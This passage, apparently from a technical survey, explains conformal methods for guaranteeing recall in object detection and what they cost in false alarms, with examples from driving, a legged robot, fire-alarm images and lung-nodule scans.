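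Choosing a different detector can mean keeping fewer boxes but enlarging them more. At a total budget of 20%, YOLOv8x kept 10 to 15 boxes per image and DETR kept 14 to 24, depending on the count-based loss. But under the pixel-wise loss, the YOLOv8x boxes had to be enlarged by 2.56 on average, while the DETR boxes hardly grew. Either detector could look better in a report that gave only the number of boxes or only how much they grew.

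### Guarantees for detected objects only

A simpler approach leaves the confidence threshold alone and calibrates only the boxes that the detector has already matched to an object. For each matched pair, the engineer computes the margin that the predicted box needs to enclose the true one, and then applies the usual rank argument to these margins. The resulting guarantee is that the enlarged box encloses the object with 90% probability, given that the detector found it. For all objects,

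share enclosed = share detected × share of detected objects enclosed.

If the detector finds 60% of the objects, a 90% guarantee of this kind ensures only that the boxes enclose 54% of them.

Such a guarantee can favour a detector that reports few objects. Andéol and colleagues compared three detectors on the railway images without further training. YOLOv5m had the lowest average precision, which summarizes precision across levels of recall, at 0.23 against 0.45 for DiffusionDet. But it needed the smallest stretch, 1.35 against 1.53, because it returned only a few, accurate boxes. When they required coverage of all the signals in an image, the ranking reversed. Under the box-wise loss, YOLOv5m needed a stretch of 13.1 even after further training on railway images, while DiffusionDet needed 3.2 without further training.

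Timans and colleagues calibrate a separate margin for each class, so a wrong label can lead the system to use the wrong margin. To account for this, they first build a label set that includes the true class with 99% probability, then use the largest margin of any class in the set. The 90% guarantee for the box then also covers objects that the detector has misclassified. On COCO and two collections of street scenes, the method met its targets with label sets that averaged no more than four classes.

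The researchers acknowledge that the guarantee still applies only to detected objects. Their detector discards boxes that score below 0.5, and an object counts as detected only if its IoU with a remaining box is at least 0.5. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover objects with no box, objects whose box scored too low, or objects whose box was badly placed. Leaving out badly placed boxes also makes the margins look better, since these boxes would need the largest corrections.

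Even among detected objects, coverage can vary with object size. In one test on street scenes, Timans and colleagues used intervals of fixed width and measured 91% coverage overall, but 99.9% for small objects and only 77% for large ones. Intervals that adapt to the disagreement among five detectors reduced the gap, covering 87% of small objects and 93% of large ones.

Researchers still use this approach. In *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026) adjust the width of the intervals to the detector's own uncertainty estimate, which avoids running several detectors. On KITTI, this raised the average IoU between the calibrated and true boxes from 75% to 80%, while coverage fell from 75% to 72%. Both coverage figures are above the guaranteed 60%, which follows from allowing a 10% error rate for each of a box's four coordinates. Coverage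 is measured over predictions, 1,589 of them on KITTI, so objects without a prediction aren't counted. The method doesn't limit how many objects the detector misses.

### Averaging over images or objects

Suppose a detector processes ten images. Nine of them show one object each, and it finds all nine. The tenth shows a crowd of eleven people, and it finds only one. Recall averaged over images is

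(9 × 1 + 1/11) / 10 = 91%,

but the detector has found only 10 of the 20 objects, so recall over objects is 50%. A 10% miss budget per image would accept this detector, although it misses nearly everyone in the crowd.

SeqCRC and the image-level methods in the railway study guarantee the average over images. Timans and colleagues instead treat every detected object as a separate sample. This gives each object equal weight but, as Andéol and colleagues note, implicitly assumes that objects in the same image are independent. Eleven people in one photograph, however, share the same light, weather and camera angle, so the detector is likely to miss several of them together. Treating images as samples requires a weaker assumption, because it allows any dependence within an image.

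An engineer can limit the share of objects missed without assuming independence within images. If no image contains more than M objects, the threshold has to satisfy

(objects missed in calibration + M) / (objects in calibration + M) ≤ α.

The extra M accounts for the worst case, a new image with the maximum number of objects, all of which the detector misses. The method is conformal risk control with a different loss, the number of missed objects minus α times the number of objects in the image, and a budget of zero. This loss can't rise as the set grows. If the detector can meet the budget in every image at its lowest threshold, the expected number of missed objects in a new image is at most α times the expected number of objects. With 3,000 objects in the calibration images, at most 20 in any image and α = 10%, the detector may miss 282 calibration objects, or 9.4%.

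Both papers by Andéol and colleagues assign zero loss to images without objects, which lowers the average. If 30% of the images were empty, a mean miss rate of 10% over all images would be 14.3% over the images that contain objects.

### The recall ceiling

Lowering the threshold can only bring back boxes that the detector produced. If it never proposed a box for an object, as happened in the street scenes of Taylor and colleagues, no threshold will recover that object, which limits the recall the detector can reach.

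The detector's clean-up step, non-maximum suppression, can further lower the maximum achievable recall. Detectors often propose many boxes for the same object, and this step deletes those that overlap heavily with a higher-scoring one. If one pedestrian stands partly behind another, it may delete the only good box for the person behind. SeqCRC calibrates what remains after this step, so it can't restore the deleted box.

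In the railway study, two of the three detectors could not meet a 10% budget without further training. Andéol and colleagues set the confidence threshold at 0.3, and these detectors returned no box above it in too many of the images with signals. The loss for such an image is 1 at any margin, because there is no box to enlarge. A lower threshold might have helped in some of these images.

After further training on 1,414 railway images, both detectors could meet the budget. Under the pixel-wise loss, this required stretching DETR's boxes by a factor of about 2 and YOLOv5m's by a factor of more than 12. At a factor of 12, a box 30 pixels wide grows to about 360 pixels, more than a quarter of the width of the image.

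A lenient matching rule can hide the limit that missed objects place on recall. If objects may share boxes, SeqCRC assumes only that the detector returns at least one box in each image that contains an object. With a wide enough margin, that box expands to fill the image and covers every object, including those the detector never found. In the COCO experiments, some combinations of losses and matching rules produced boxes as large as the image. With one-to-one matching, the method requires at least as many boxes as objects.

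An engineer can measure the ceiling by setting the threshold as low as it will go, adding no margin and matching boxes to objects one to one. The share of objects left unmatched is the lowest miss rate that changing the threshold alone can achieve under that matching rule. Going lower requires changing the detector or its clean-up step, or accepting a looser definition of a found object.

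## When a false positive can be tolerated

Most ways of finding more objects also add false boxes, so anyone who relies on a recall-only guarantee must be able to tolerate them. The usual argument that they can is that a missed object is more dangerous and harder to correct than a false box. A missed pedestrian can lead to a collision, and because the detector gives no sign of the miss, neither the driver nor any other part of the system has a reason to intervene. A false alarm leads to a slowdown or a second look, and the second look usually corrects it.

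Zandi and colleagues argue that their pedestrian warning device can tolerate false positives. In their view, a false alert is a needless buzz or announcement that "the user can ignore", whereas people will walk into an obstacle that the device fails to announce. They add that the exact position of a box hardly matters for a warning, since a badly placed box still produces an alert.

The weak point is the assumption that pedestrians "can ignore" a false alert. A distracted pedestrian can look up from the phone and see that the pavement is clear, but a blind pedestrian has to slow down and feel for the obstacle, or learn to disregard some alerts, including true ones. The six detectors in the study also had a precision of 90% to 93%, so at most about one alert in ten was false. Even if the argument is convincing at that rate, it may not be when there are ten false alerts for every true one.

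The argument also compares a single miss with a single false alarm. It shows that the miss is worse, but a user choosing a threshold needs to know how many times worse.

### The cost rule

The exchange rate, λ, is the number of false alarms a user accepts to avoid one miss. Taylor and colleagues derive from it a rule for which boxes to keep. Suppose a box has probability p of being a real object. Keeping it adds 1 − p false alarms on average. Dropping it adds p misses on average, and each miss is as bad as λ false alarms, so the expected cost of dropping it is λp. Keeping the box is the cheaper choice when

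1 − p ≤ λp, which is the same as p ≥ 1/(1 + λ).

With λ = 1, the system keeps boxes that are at least 50% likely to contain an object. With λ = 19, the threshold is 5%, so the system keeps a box even when the odds are 19 to 1 that nothing is there. With λ = 99, the threshold is 1%.

The table gives an invented example, in which a detector proposes 1,400 boxes during a drive and 160 of them are real objects.

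| Probability that a box is real | Boxes | Real | False | False alarms per object found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 90 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 30% | 100 | 30 | 70 | 2.3 |
| 10% | 200 | 20 | 180 | 9 |
| 2% | 1,000 | 20 | 980 | 49 |

A user with λ = 19 keeps the first three rows. The system then finds 140 objects, misses 20 and raises 260 false alarms. If each miss counts as 19 false alarms, the total is 640. The total would be 1,240 if the user kept every box and 840 if they kept only the first two rows. The average is under two false alarms per object found, far below 19, because λ limits the false alarms per additional object found at the last box kept, and earlier boxes add fewer per object.

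The rule minimizes expected loss only if the probabilities are accurate. Taylor and colleagues estimate them with a model trained on the detector's outputs for 21,831 street images. On other images from the same collection, the estimates were off by about 0.1 percentage points on average. In fog they were too low, and boxes with estimates near the 9.1% cut (λ = 10) were real 17% of the time. The system therefore rejects boxes just below the cut in fog, even though accepting them would add only about five false alarms per real object found and the user was willing to accept ten.

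### The exchange rate behind a miss budget

A team that sets a maximum miss rate also implicitly sets how many false alarms it will accept to find one more object. Suppose the team in the example above sets the maximum at 10%. That allows 16 misses, so the system has to find four of the 20 objects in the bottom row. Finding them takes about 200 more boxes, of which 196 are false. That is 49 false alarms per object, which makes sense only if a miss is at least 49 times as bad as a false alarm. A maximum of 30% would put the threshold in the second row, where there are 2.3 false alarms per object.

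The implied rate depends on the detector and the conditions as well as on the budget. If fog lowered the probability of the last boxes needed from 2% to 0.5%, the same 10% budget would imply a λ of 199, about four times the rate at 2%. At least one of the two rates must be wrong for a user whose view of the harms is the same in fog. This dependence could also explain how a single 20% budget produced the wide range of false positive counts that Taylor and colleagues measured.

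Tuning a detector for a benchmark score has the same effect. The F-score combines precision and recall into one number, with a weight β that sets the importance of recall. For the best F-score a detector can reach, F*, Taylor and colleagues give the equivalent exchange rate as

λ = (1 + β²)/F* − 1.

For their detector, the common F1 score (β = 1) corresponds to a λ of about 1.8, and the F2 score, which favours recall, to about 6.2. An engineer who picks the threshold with the best F1 score therefore treats a missed road user as less than twice as bad as a false alarm, a ratio few people would choose if asked directly.

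A system can use both a miss budget and a user-chosen λ. Raising λ only adds boxes, so it can't raise the miss rate, and conformal risk control can calibrate λ as it would a threshold. Taylor and colleagues plan to do this for each weather condition, then use the larger of the calibrated value and the user's. The miss guarantee would then hold, and the system would be at least as cautious as the user asked.

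The cost rule assumes that every false positive does the same harm, whether it is the first or the tenth, and whether the box is on the far pavement or directly ahead. That is a fair approximation for a device that only beeps, but it fails for a vehicle that has to steer around whatever the detector reports.

### Avoiding everything in the set

A vehicle's planner doesn't have to decide which boxes are real. It can restrict itself to actions that would be safe if all of them were. In general terms, the planner takes a prediction set C(X) of possible states of the world and allows only

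actions that are safe for every y in C(X).

If the true state is in the set, every allowed action is safe. So if the set contains the true state with a probability of at least 95%, all the allowed actions are safe with at least that probability. Adding false items to the set can remove allowed actions but can never add an unsafe one. False positives are most tolerable in this case because they reduce the planner's options without weakening the safety guarantee.

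The argument holds only if the set contains every true object, which a low average miss rate doesn't ensure. For this use, the engineer has to calibrate with the strict loss that counts a scene as a failure if the detector misses any object that matters to the planner.

A car in the middle lane of an empty three-lane motorway can stay in its lane or move left or right, and its planner rejects any lane with a box in it. A phantom (a box around nothing) in the middle lane forces a lane change. A phantom in the left lane has no effect, since the car wasn't going there. Phantoms in all three lanes leave the planner with no action, although the road is empty and the detector has missed nothing. If a lorry has broken down in the middle lane, phantoms in the other two are enough, so false positives do the most damage when real obstacles already limit where the car can go.

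The damage also grows faster than the number of phantoms. If each of the three lanes independently has a 10% chance of containing a phantom, all three are blocked in 0.1% of scenes. Raising that chance to 50% produces five times as many phantoms but blocks all three lanes 125 times as often, in 12.5% of scenes.

Bao, Min and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* that an empty list of actions trivially satisfies the safety guarantee. A planner that returns an empty list is the counterpart of a predictor that reports everything. The vehicle still has to do something, and the guarantee doesn't cover that action.

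### Calibrating the actions instead of the set

Bao and colleagues argue that planning against a prediction set is stricter than necessary. Suppose the detector misses a parked van on the hard shoulder, where the planner would never steer. The prediction set does not cover the truth, but every action on the list is still safe. Under a guarantee on the prediction set, this miss still counts as a failure, and the set must be larger to avoid it, which can remove useful actions elsewhere.

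Their method, Directed Inclusion Safety Calibration (DISC), calibrates the safety of the list of actions directly. It needs a family of lists that shrink as a caution level rises. One such family comes from planning against larger and larger prediction sets. The engineer fixes the family in advance and then proceeds as follows:

1. For each calibration case, where the truth is known, find the lowest caution level at which every action on the list is safe. This level is the case's score.
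2. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest.
3. Set the caution level at the score with rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. With 199 cases and α = 5%, this is the 190th lowest.
4. Use this level for every new case.

If the cases are exchangeable, then the probability that a new list contains an unsafe action is at most 5%, by the usual rank argument.

The ordinary method scores each case by the caution level at which the prediction set first includes the truth. At that level the list contains no unsafe actions, so the DISC score is never higher than the ordinary one. The calibrated caution level is therefore never higher under DISC, and the DISC list always contains every action on the ordinary list.

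The difference can determine whether the planner has any options. Bao and colleagues simulated a vehicle that has to keep its distance from another road user. A neural network predicts the other road user's path ten steps ahead, but occasionally the actual path is a whole lane away from the prediction. These rare errors enlarge the prediction set everywhere, even when the stray path is nowhere near the vehicle. When the vehicle had to keep a minimum distance at every step, with a 90% safety target, planning against the prediction set never left any actions available. DISC often left some, and every action on its list was safe about 90% of the time, matching the target.

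#### The object detection test

Bao and colleagues also tested the method on 3,205 COCO photographs of people, vehicles and street fixtures, using a small detector, YOLOv11n. Here an "action" means keeping the detector's k most confident boxes. It is safe for an object if at least one kept box has the right class and covers at least 60% of the object. The target was a safe action for 90% of objects. They compared the method with one that calibrates the largest prediction error over all possible values of k.

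| Method | Objects covered | Boxes kept, mean | Boxes kept, median | Share of image covered by boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DISC | 90.0% | 12.4 | 6 | 38% |
| Comparison method | 95.2% | 82.8 | 100 | 58% |

In this test, the set of safe actions is larger when the minimum list is shorter. For an image with 100 candidate boxes, a minimum of 12 leaves 89 safe values of k, about five times as many as the 18 left by a minimum of 83. The comparison method overshot its target by five percentage points by keeping nearly seven times as many boxes.

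However, the gain is over a very loose competing method. In this version, DISC amounts to a single calibrated confidence threshold, much like the rank procedure for recall. Keeping every box that scored above 0.05 gave 10.3 boxes per image and covered 88.8% of the objects, while a threshold of 0.02 gave 18.1 boxes and covered 92.0%. DISC falls between these two results, so its advantage over them is that it reaches the target without trial and error. The calibration also treats objects in the same photograph as separate cases.

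The test can't show whether a vehicle could cope with the remaining false boxes. In the test, an outcome is safe if a kept box covers the object, so an extra box can never make it less safe. The simulated drive is better evidence, because there the extra caution used up the vehicle's room to manoeuvre.

### When outcomes are better or worse

In the examples so far, an action is either safe or unsafe. Usually safety is a matter of degree, and someone has to weigh a small, certain delay against an unlikely disaster. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* that prediction sets suit decision-makers who care more about the outcome they can count on with high probability, say 95%, than about the average outcome. In finance, this quantity is the value at risk.

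The matching rule is to choose the action whose worst loss over the set is smallest. If the set contains the truth with 95% probability, the actual loss is no greater than that worst loss with at least 95% probability. Kiyani and colleagues prove that, for α below one half, no other rule does better in the worst case when the decision-maker knows only the set and its coverage.

They also prove that even someone who knew all the probabilities could reach the best possible value at risk by planning against a well-chosen set. This set contains every outcome for which the action recommended by the best policy has a loss no higher than the policy can guarantee. By definition, the truth is in the set 95% of the time, and planning against the set guarantees a loss no higher than the policy's.

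This result explains why some false items are free and others expensive. The table shows invented losses for a car that sees something ahead.

| Action | Clear road | Plastic bag | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Slow down | 3 | 3 | 100 |
| Stop | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If the set contains only "clear road", the rule is to keep speed. Adding a false "plastic bag" doesn't change that action, and the guaranteed loss rises only from 0 to 1. Adding a false "pedestrian" makes the car stop. Once "pedestrian" is in the set, adding "plastic bag" doesn't increase the loss. The number of items is therefore a poor guide to the loss a set causes, and an engineer would do better to measure how often false items change the action.

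*Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) distinguishes a valid guarantee, which any set with the required coverage gives, from the best guarantee, which requires an optimized set. Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm, Risk-Averse Calibration, builds such optimized sets from a model's estimated probabilities. In tests on medical diagnosis and recommendations, it gave better guaranteed results than standard conformal methods at the same level of safety.

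#### The outcomes left out of the set

The value at risk disregards how bad things get in the remaining 5% of cases. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, object that most users care about the average loss, and a rare disaster can dominate an average. They ask for the worst average loss that is compatible with the set's coverage. An adversary would put as much probability as allowed, α, on the worst outcome outside the set and the rest on the worst outcome inside it. This gives

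worst average loss = inside + α × max(outside − inside, 0),

where "inside" and "outside" are the action's largest losses in and out of the set.

When the set contains only "clear road" and α = 5%, the formula gives a worst average loss of 0 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 for keeping speed, 3 + 0.05 × 97 = 7.85 for slowing down, and 10 for stopping. A driver who follows the set alone keeps speed, but one who minimizes the worst average loss slows down, even though the set does not include a pedestrian. With α = 0.1%, the worst average loss for keeping speed falls to 1, which makes it the best choice.

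A driving system can guard against a pedestrian its detector may have missed by lowering α, which brings more false items into the set, or by driving a little more cautiously whatever the set contains. Driving more cautiously adds no false positives, but someone has to put a figure on the losses. Wang and Dobriban found that their version of this approach made fewer critical mistakes than planning against the set alone, especially when errors outside the set led to large losses. Their theory assumes that coverage holds for every kind of input, which calibration can't generally guarantee, so the evidence for a practical benefit comes from these experiments.

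The outcome may also depend on the action, as when a pedestrian steps back because the car sounds its horn. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) considers one prediction set per action and a decision-maker who picks the action whose set has the best worst case. Besides narrowing the choice, a false outcome can then shift it to another action. For example, if the set for braking wrongly includes a skid, the rule may favour swerving. A separate coverage guarantee for each set isn't enough either. With three actions at 95% coverage each, the set for the chosen action could miss the true outcome as often as 15% of the time, because the rule favours sets from which a bad outcome is missing.

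### A robot that pads its obstacles

*Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) describes an early complete system of this kind, a four-legged robot that crosses a room full of chairs. A pretrained detector draws three-dimensional boxes around the chairs, and calibration sets how much padding to add to each side.

The robot's plan affects its route and so the angles from which it sees the chairs. Padding that is wide enough on average could fail on the route the robot takes. To account for this, the researchers simulated 400 rooms and ran the detector from 2,000 positions in each. A room's score was the smallest padding that made the boxes cover every visible chair from every position. Keeping 85% of new rooms free of errors required 0.73 metres of padding, whereas calibrating on the average over positions added only 0.02 metres.

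Padding of that size would fill much of a small room, but the robot can remove most of it as it moves. It treats a spot as occupied only if every view so far has marked it so. This is safe because the calibration covers all positions at once. If the padded boxes contain the chairs in every view, so does the space common to all the views. The false part of each box soon disappears because it differs from view to view.

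In 30 real layouts with four to eight chairs each, the robot avoided collisions in 90% of trials, above the promised 85%. The version with 0.02 metres of padding hit a chair in half of the trials. But padding also kept the robot from finishing some journeys. In simulation, with detectors first tuned on some of the rooms, the robot reached its goal in 94% of rooms with 0.64 metres of padding and in 76% with 0.93 metres, without a collision in either case. In the narrowest real passages, about 1.8 metres wide, the padding left a gap of about 0.4 metres.

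### Conditions for tolerance

This robot could tolerate so much padding because it walks at no more than 0.8 metres per second among chairs that don't move, and if it finds no way through, it can stand still without harming anyone. Other systems can tolerate false positives to the extent that they share these conditions.

False positives can be tolerated only if the planner still has a safe action after ruling out everything they block. Engineers can check this by counting how often the list of safe actions is empty, as Bao and colleagues did in their simulated drive. Counting false positives per image doesn't measure this, because one in a lane the car needs can matter more than ten beside the road.

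The remaining action must carry little risk. Stopping is harmless for a slow robot, but on a motorway another vehicle may be close behind. The safety argument covers only the hazards that the planner checks, so a set of objects ahead of the car doesn't make hard braking safe. Changing lanes to avoid an object that isn't there can also take the car towards an obstacle that the detector missed and that the car would have passed safely in its original lane.

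False positives can be tolerated only if they don't hide true items. Adding an item to a mathematical set never removes another, but in a real system it can remove or delay a true one. Bao and colleagues kept at most 100 boxes per image, so enough confident false boxes would push a real object off the list. The step that deletes overlapping boxes can remove a correct box because a false one beside it scored higher. A device that speaks its warnings can announce only one at a time, so a person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers almost three metres during a two-second false warning before the next one can start.

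Finally, where the system relies on people, they have to keep responding. A warning that nobody acts on is as useless as a miss, so the recall that matters is the detector's recall multiplied by the share of true alerts that people act on. Suppose a lower threshold raises the detector's recall from 90% to 98%, but the extra false alarms reduce that share from 95% to 85%. People then react to 83.3% of obstacles, down from 85.5%.

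## What guaranteed recall costs in false alarms

Under a recall-only guarantee, the lowest-scoring positive cases determine the threshold, and the false alarm rate is the share of negative cases that score at or above it. In the earlier example with 199 positive calibration cases, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score, so a better model that raised only the 189 scores above it would have the same false alarm rate.

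### How far the scores overlap

Suppose the scores of negative cases follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores of positive cases have the same spread but a higher mean, d, which is called the separation. With plenty of calibration data, the threshold for a miss budget α is d − z, where z is 1.645 for a 5% budget and 2.326 for 1%. The false alarm rate is the share of negative cases above that threshold:

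false alarm rate = 1 − Φ(d − z),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. At a separation of 2 and a 5% budget, the threshold is 0.355, and 36% of negative cases score higher than that.

| Separation | 10% miss budget | 5% miss budget | 1% miss budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (scores carry no information) | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 2 | 24% | 36% | 63% |
| 3 | 4.3% | 8.8% | 25% |
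| 4 | 0.3% | 0.9% | 4.7% |

Every system in the table meets its guarantee, but the weaker ones produce more false alarms. Tightening the budget from 5% to 1% adds 27 percentage points to the false alarm rate at a separation of 2 and only about 4 points at a separation of 4. The relative increase is larger for the better model, whose rate rises about fivefold. People who have seen a good model produce few false alarms at a 5% budget can therefore easily underestimate how many it will produce at 1%.

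Luo and colleagues made the same argument about warning systems in 2021, noting that even with unlimited calibration data, the overlap between safe and unsafe scores limits how low the false alarm rate can go at a given miss rate. In one of their tests, the system had to warn of robot grasps that would fail, using a neural network's estimates of whether each grasp would succeed. The false alarm rate was 4% at a 10% miss budget and 11% at 5%, close to the table's figures for a separation of 3. When they replaced the network's estimates with random numbers, the false alarm rate rose to 90–95%. For driver warnings based on predicted distances to other cars, the scores separated safe and unsafe cases much better, and false alarm rates were generally well below 1% on one of the two driving data sets.

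Too little calibration data also raises the false alarm rate. Luo and colleagues prove that with T unsafe examples and a miss budget α, no warning system that relies only on the ranking of scores can guarantee staying within the budget with a false alarm rate below 1 − (T + 1)α. With nine examples and a 5% budget, this minimum is 50%, however good the model. A threshold at the lowest of nine scores misses a new unsafe case with a probability of one in ten. To reduce that to 5%, the system would have to ignore the threshold half of the time and flag everything. The minimum reaches zero at 19 examples, and from there on the false alarm rate depends mostly on how much the safe and unsafe scores overlap.

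### Fire alarms on D-Fire

In *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, Sandireddy (2026) measured the false alarms that come with guaranteed recall on D-Fire, a public collection of images of fires, smoke and scenes with neither. Sandireddy tested two small, public detectors trained on D-Fire, YOLOv8n and YOLOv5s, on the 4,306 images reserved for testing. According to *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026), 2,005 of these images show no fire or smoke, which leaves 2,301 positive images.

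A detector returns boxes, but a fire alarm needs one decision per image. Sandireddy compared three rules for turning the boxes into a single score:

- The max rule takes the confidence of the most confident box.
- The noisy-OR rule combines the three most confident boxes as if they were independent pieces of evidence, so three boxes at 0.3 give a score of 1 − 0.7³, or 0.66.
- The area-gated rule is the max rule without boxes that cover less than 0.1% of the image, which are often noise.

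Sandireddy split the images at random into two halves, set the threshold from the positive images in one half using the rank procedure, and measured both error rates on the other half. The mean miss rate over 200 splits was within the budget for every combination of detector, rule and budget. The table gives the mean false alarm rates.

| Detector | Rule | 10% miss budget | 5% miss budget | 1% miss budget |
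|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | Max | 1.3% | 2.3% | 9.2% |
| YOLOv8n | Noisy-OR | 1.0% | 1.9% | 8.4% |
| YOLOv8n | Area-gated | 1.5% | 3.0% | 19.1% |
| YOLOv5s | Max | 0.8% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| YOLOv5s | Noisy-OR | 0.5% | 1.2% | 6.7% |
| YOLOv5s | Area-gated | 0.8% | 1.9% | 21.9% |

The alarm goes off for 1.2% to 3.0% of the images without fire or smoke at a 5% budget, and for 6.7% to 21.9% of them at a 1% budget.

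The two normal curves predict this rise fairly well. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. For YOLOv8n with the max rule, the AUC was 0.993, which corresponds to a separation of about 3.5. Normal curves that far apart give false alarm rates of 1.4%, 3.4% and 12.5% for the three budgets, compared with the measured 1.3%, 2.3% and 9.2%.

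The AUC is still a poor guide to the false alarm rate at a strict budget, because it depends on all the positive images, while the threshold depends on the few hardest ones. YOLOv5s with the area-gated rule had an AUC of 0.992, almost the same as YOLOv8n with the max rule, but its false alarm rate at a 1% budget was more than twice as high.

At about the same recall, a weaker system raises many more false alarms on the same images. Before any filtering, the surveillance system in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* detected 89.7% of the positive D-Fire images and raised false alarms on 19.4% of the negative ones. Under the normal model, its result corresponds to a separation of only about 2.1. Sandireddy's two detectors raised false alarms on 0.5% to 1.5% of the negative images.

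Comparing detectors at the same threshold can be misleading. With the max rule and a threshold of 0.25, YOLOv5s has the higher false alarm rate, 2.9% against 2.4%, but it misses fewer fires. When both are calibrated to a 5% miss budget, YOLOv5s has the lower rate, 1.4% against 2.3%.

#### Fires with a score of zero

Each half of the test set contains about 1,150 positive images, so a 1% budget puts the threshold at the eleventh-lowest positive score in the calibration half. Sandireddy found that YOLOv8n had returned no box for some of the lowest-scoring positive images, even at a confidence of 0.001. These included a tiny fire on the horizon at sunset and a faint plume in haze.

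These images score zero, so catching them would require a threshold of zero, which would set off the alarm for every image. Missing them counts against the miss budget. If six of the ten permitted misses were such images, the threshold would have to be low enough to catch all but four of the remaining positive images, including some in which the fire is barely visible. Many fog banks and street lamps would also score above that threshold.

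The area-gated rule makes this worse. In some of the hardest images, the only evidence is a small box around a distant fire, and the rule discards it. The threshold then has to fall almost to zero, which explains the false alarm rates of about 20%.

Doubtful labels have the same effect. In one of the images with a score of zero, the annotators had labelled a white plume from a power plant's cooling towers as smoke. When only ten misses are allowed, a few such labels can lower the threshold for every image the system processes.

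### The price of one more fire

A false alarm rate of 9.2% may sound acceptable, but fires are rare, so most images that a camera takes can only produce false alarms. Adjusting for prevalence, as in the earlier formula for precision, gives the price of a stricter budget:

extra false alarms per extra fire image caught = (rise in false alarm rate / rise in recall) × (1 − prevalence) / prevalence.

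For YOLOv8n with the max rule, tightening the budget from 5% to 1% lowered the measured miss rate from 4.8% to 0.9% and raised the false alarm rate from 2.3% to 9.2%. If one image in 1,000 shows a fire or smoke, the price is

(0.092 − 0.023) / (0.048 − 0.009) × 999 ≈ 1,770.

The next table applies the measured rates to a million images, of which 1,000 show fire or smoke.

| Miss budget | Fire images caught | False alarms | False alarms per fire image caught | Extra false alarms per extra fire image |
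|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 902 | 13,000 | 14 | – |
| 5% | 952 | 23,000 | 24 | 200 |
| 1% | 991 | 91,900 | 93 | 1,770 |

At a 1% budget, there are on average 93 false alarms per fire image caught, but the last 39 fire images add far more than that per image. An operator who moves from 5% to 1% accepts an exchange rate λ of about 1,770 false alarms per extra fire image, nearly nine times the rate for moving from 10% to 5%. For the other combinations of detector and rule, the rate for the same move is between about 1,370 and 5,120.

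On the D-Fire test set, the same step adds only about 1.5 false alarms for each extra fire image it catches. More than half of the D-Fire collection shows fire or smoke, since GAIA, the group that built it, lists 9,838 of the roughly 21,500 images as having neither. This proportion doesn't affect the miss guarantee, but it does affect the number of false alarms per extra fire image caught. That number would be about 100 times as high for a camera that sees fire in one image in 100,000 as for one that sees it in one in 1,000.

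The figure of 1,770 also assumes that ordinary scenes resemble D-Fire's negative images, which may be harder because many of them show things that people could mistake for fire or smoke. The highest-scoring ones included foggy woodland, mountains under cloud and a bedroom with a glowing lamp on the wall. If a camera's usual view set off the alarm a tenth as often at both thresholds, the figure would fall to about 177. Some of the false alarms may also have been correct detections. Several came from fixed hillside cameras, where the detector had marked a small spot near the horizon, and Sandireddy could not tell whether it was unlabelled distant smoke.

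The calculation counts images, but a real fire usually appears in many images in a row, so missing one may only delay the alarm. The number of false alarms per additional fire detected could therefore be very different from the number per additional image detected, and a study of single photographs can't provide the per-fire number.

### Nodules on which radiologists disagree

The cooling towers are an isolated case of a doubtful label. In lung scans, doubtful labels are common, and they can change the number of false alarms under a guarantee by a factor of about fifty. In LIDC-IDRI, a public collection of 1,018 chest scans, four experienced radiologists checked each scan for nodules, small growths that may be early cancers. They first worked alone, then saw each other's anonymous marks and could revise their own, but they didn't have to agree. At least one radiologist marked each of 2,669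 lesions as a nodule of 3 millimetres or more, but all four did so for only 928 of them.

A limit on the share of nodules missed therefore requires a decision about which lesions count as nodules. Hulsman, Comte and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection*, compared four definitions, requiring marks from at least one, two, three or all four radiologists. They used a public detector trained on 601 of the scans, using only nodules that at least three radiologists had marked. For each definition, they applied conformal risk control to the remaining scans that were of sufficient quality and contained at least one such nodule, with a 10% limit on the share of nodules missed per scan. They repeated this for 10,000 random splits into calibration and test halves.

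A box counted as correct if it overlapped a nodule at all, since a radiologist would examine the spot anyway. Only one box could match each nodule, so extra boxes on the same nodule counted as false positives. The table compares the calibrated results with those for an uncalibrated threshold of 0.5.

| Radiologists who marked the nodule | Scans | Recall at threshold 0.5 | False positives per scan at threshold 0.5 | False positives per scan with a 10% miss budget |
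|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 277 | 71% | 1.66 | 118.35 |
| At least 2 | 197 | 83% | 2.06 | 14.24 |
| At least 3 | 98 | 90% | 1.70 | 2.25 |
| All 4 | 83 | 91% | 2.04 | 2.75 |

The guarantee held equally well under all four definitions, with mean recall of about 91% after calibration. Clinical systems usually produce one to four false positives per scan. The detector stays within that range for nodules that at least three radiologists marked, but exceeds it about thirtyfold when one radiologist's mark is enough. Hulsman and colleagues conclude that a system with over a hundred false positives per scan would be of no practical use to radiologists.

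Disagreement among radiologists produces false positives when the definition of a nodule includes doubtful lesions. The detector has to find most of these lesions, and many get low scores, so the threshold has to be low enough that it also admits many spots no radiologist marked. Under the broadest definition, this lower threshold adds about 265 false positives for each additional nodule found, compared with a threshold of 0.5.

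If the definition excludes doubtful lesions, a box around one of them counts as a false positive, even though a radiologist may have marked the same spot. This probably explains why, at a threshold of 0.5, the detector has more false positives when all four radiologists must agree than when three are enough. The difference is small here, about a third of a false positive per scan, but the strictest definition counts some boxes as errors that three of the four radiologists would accept.

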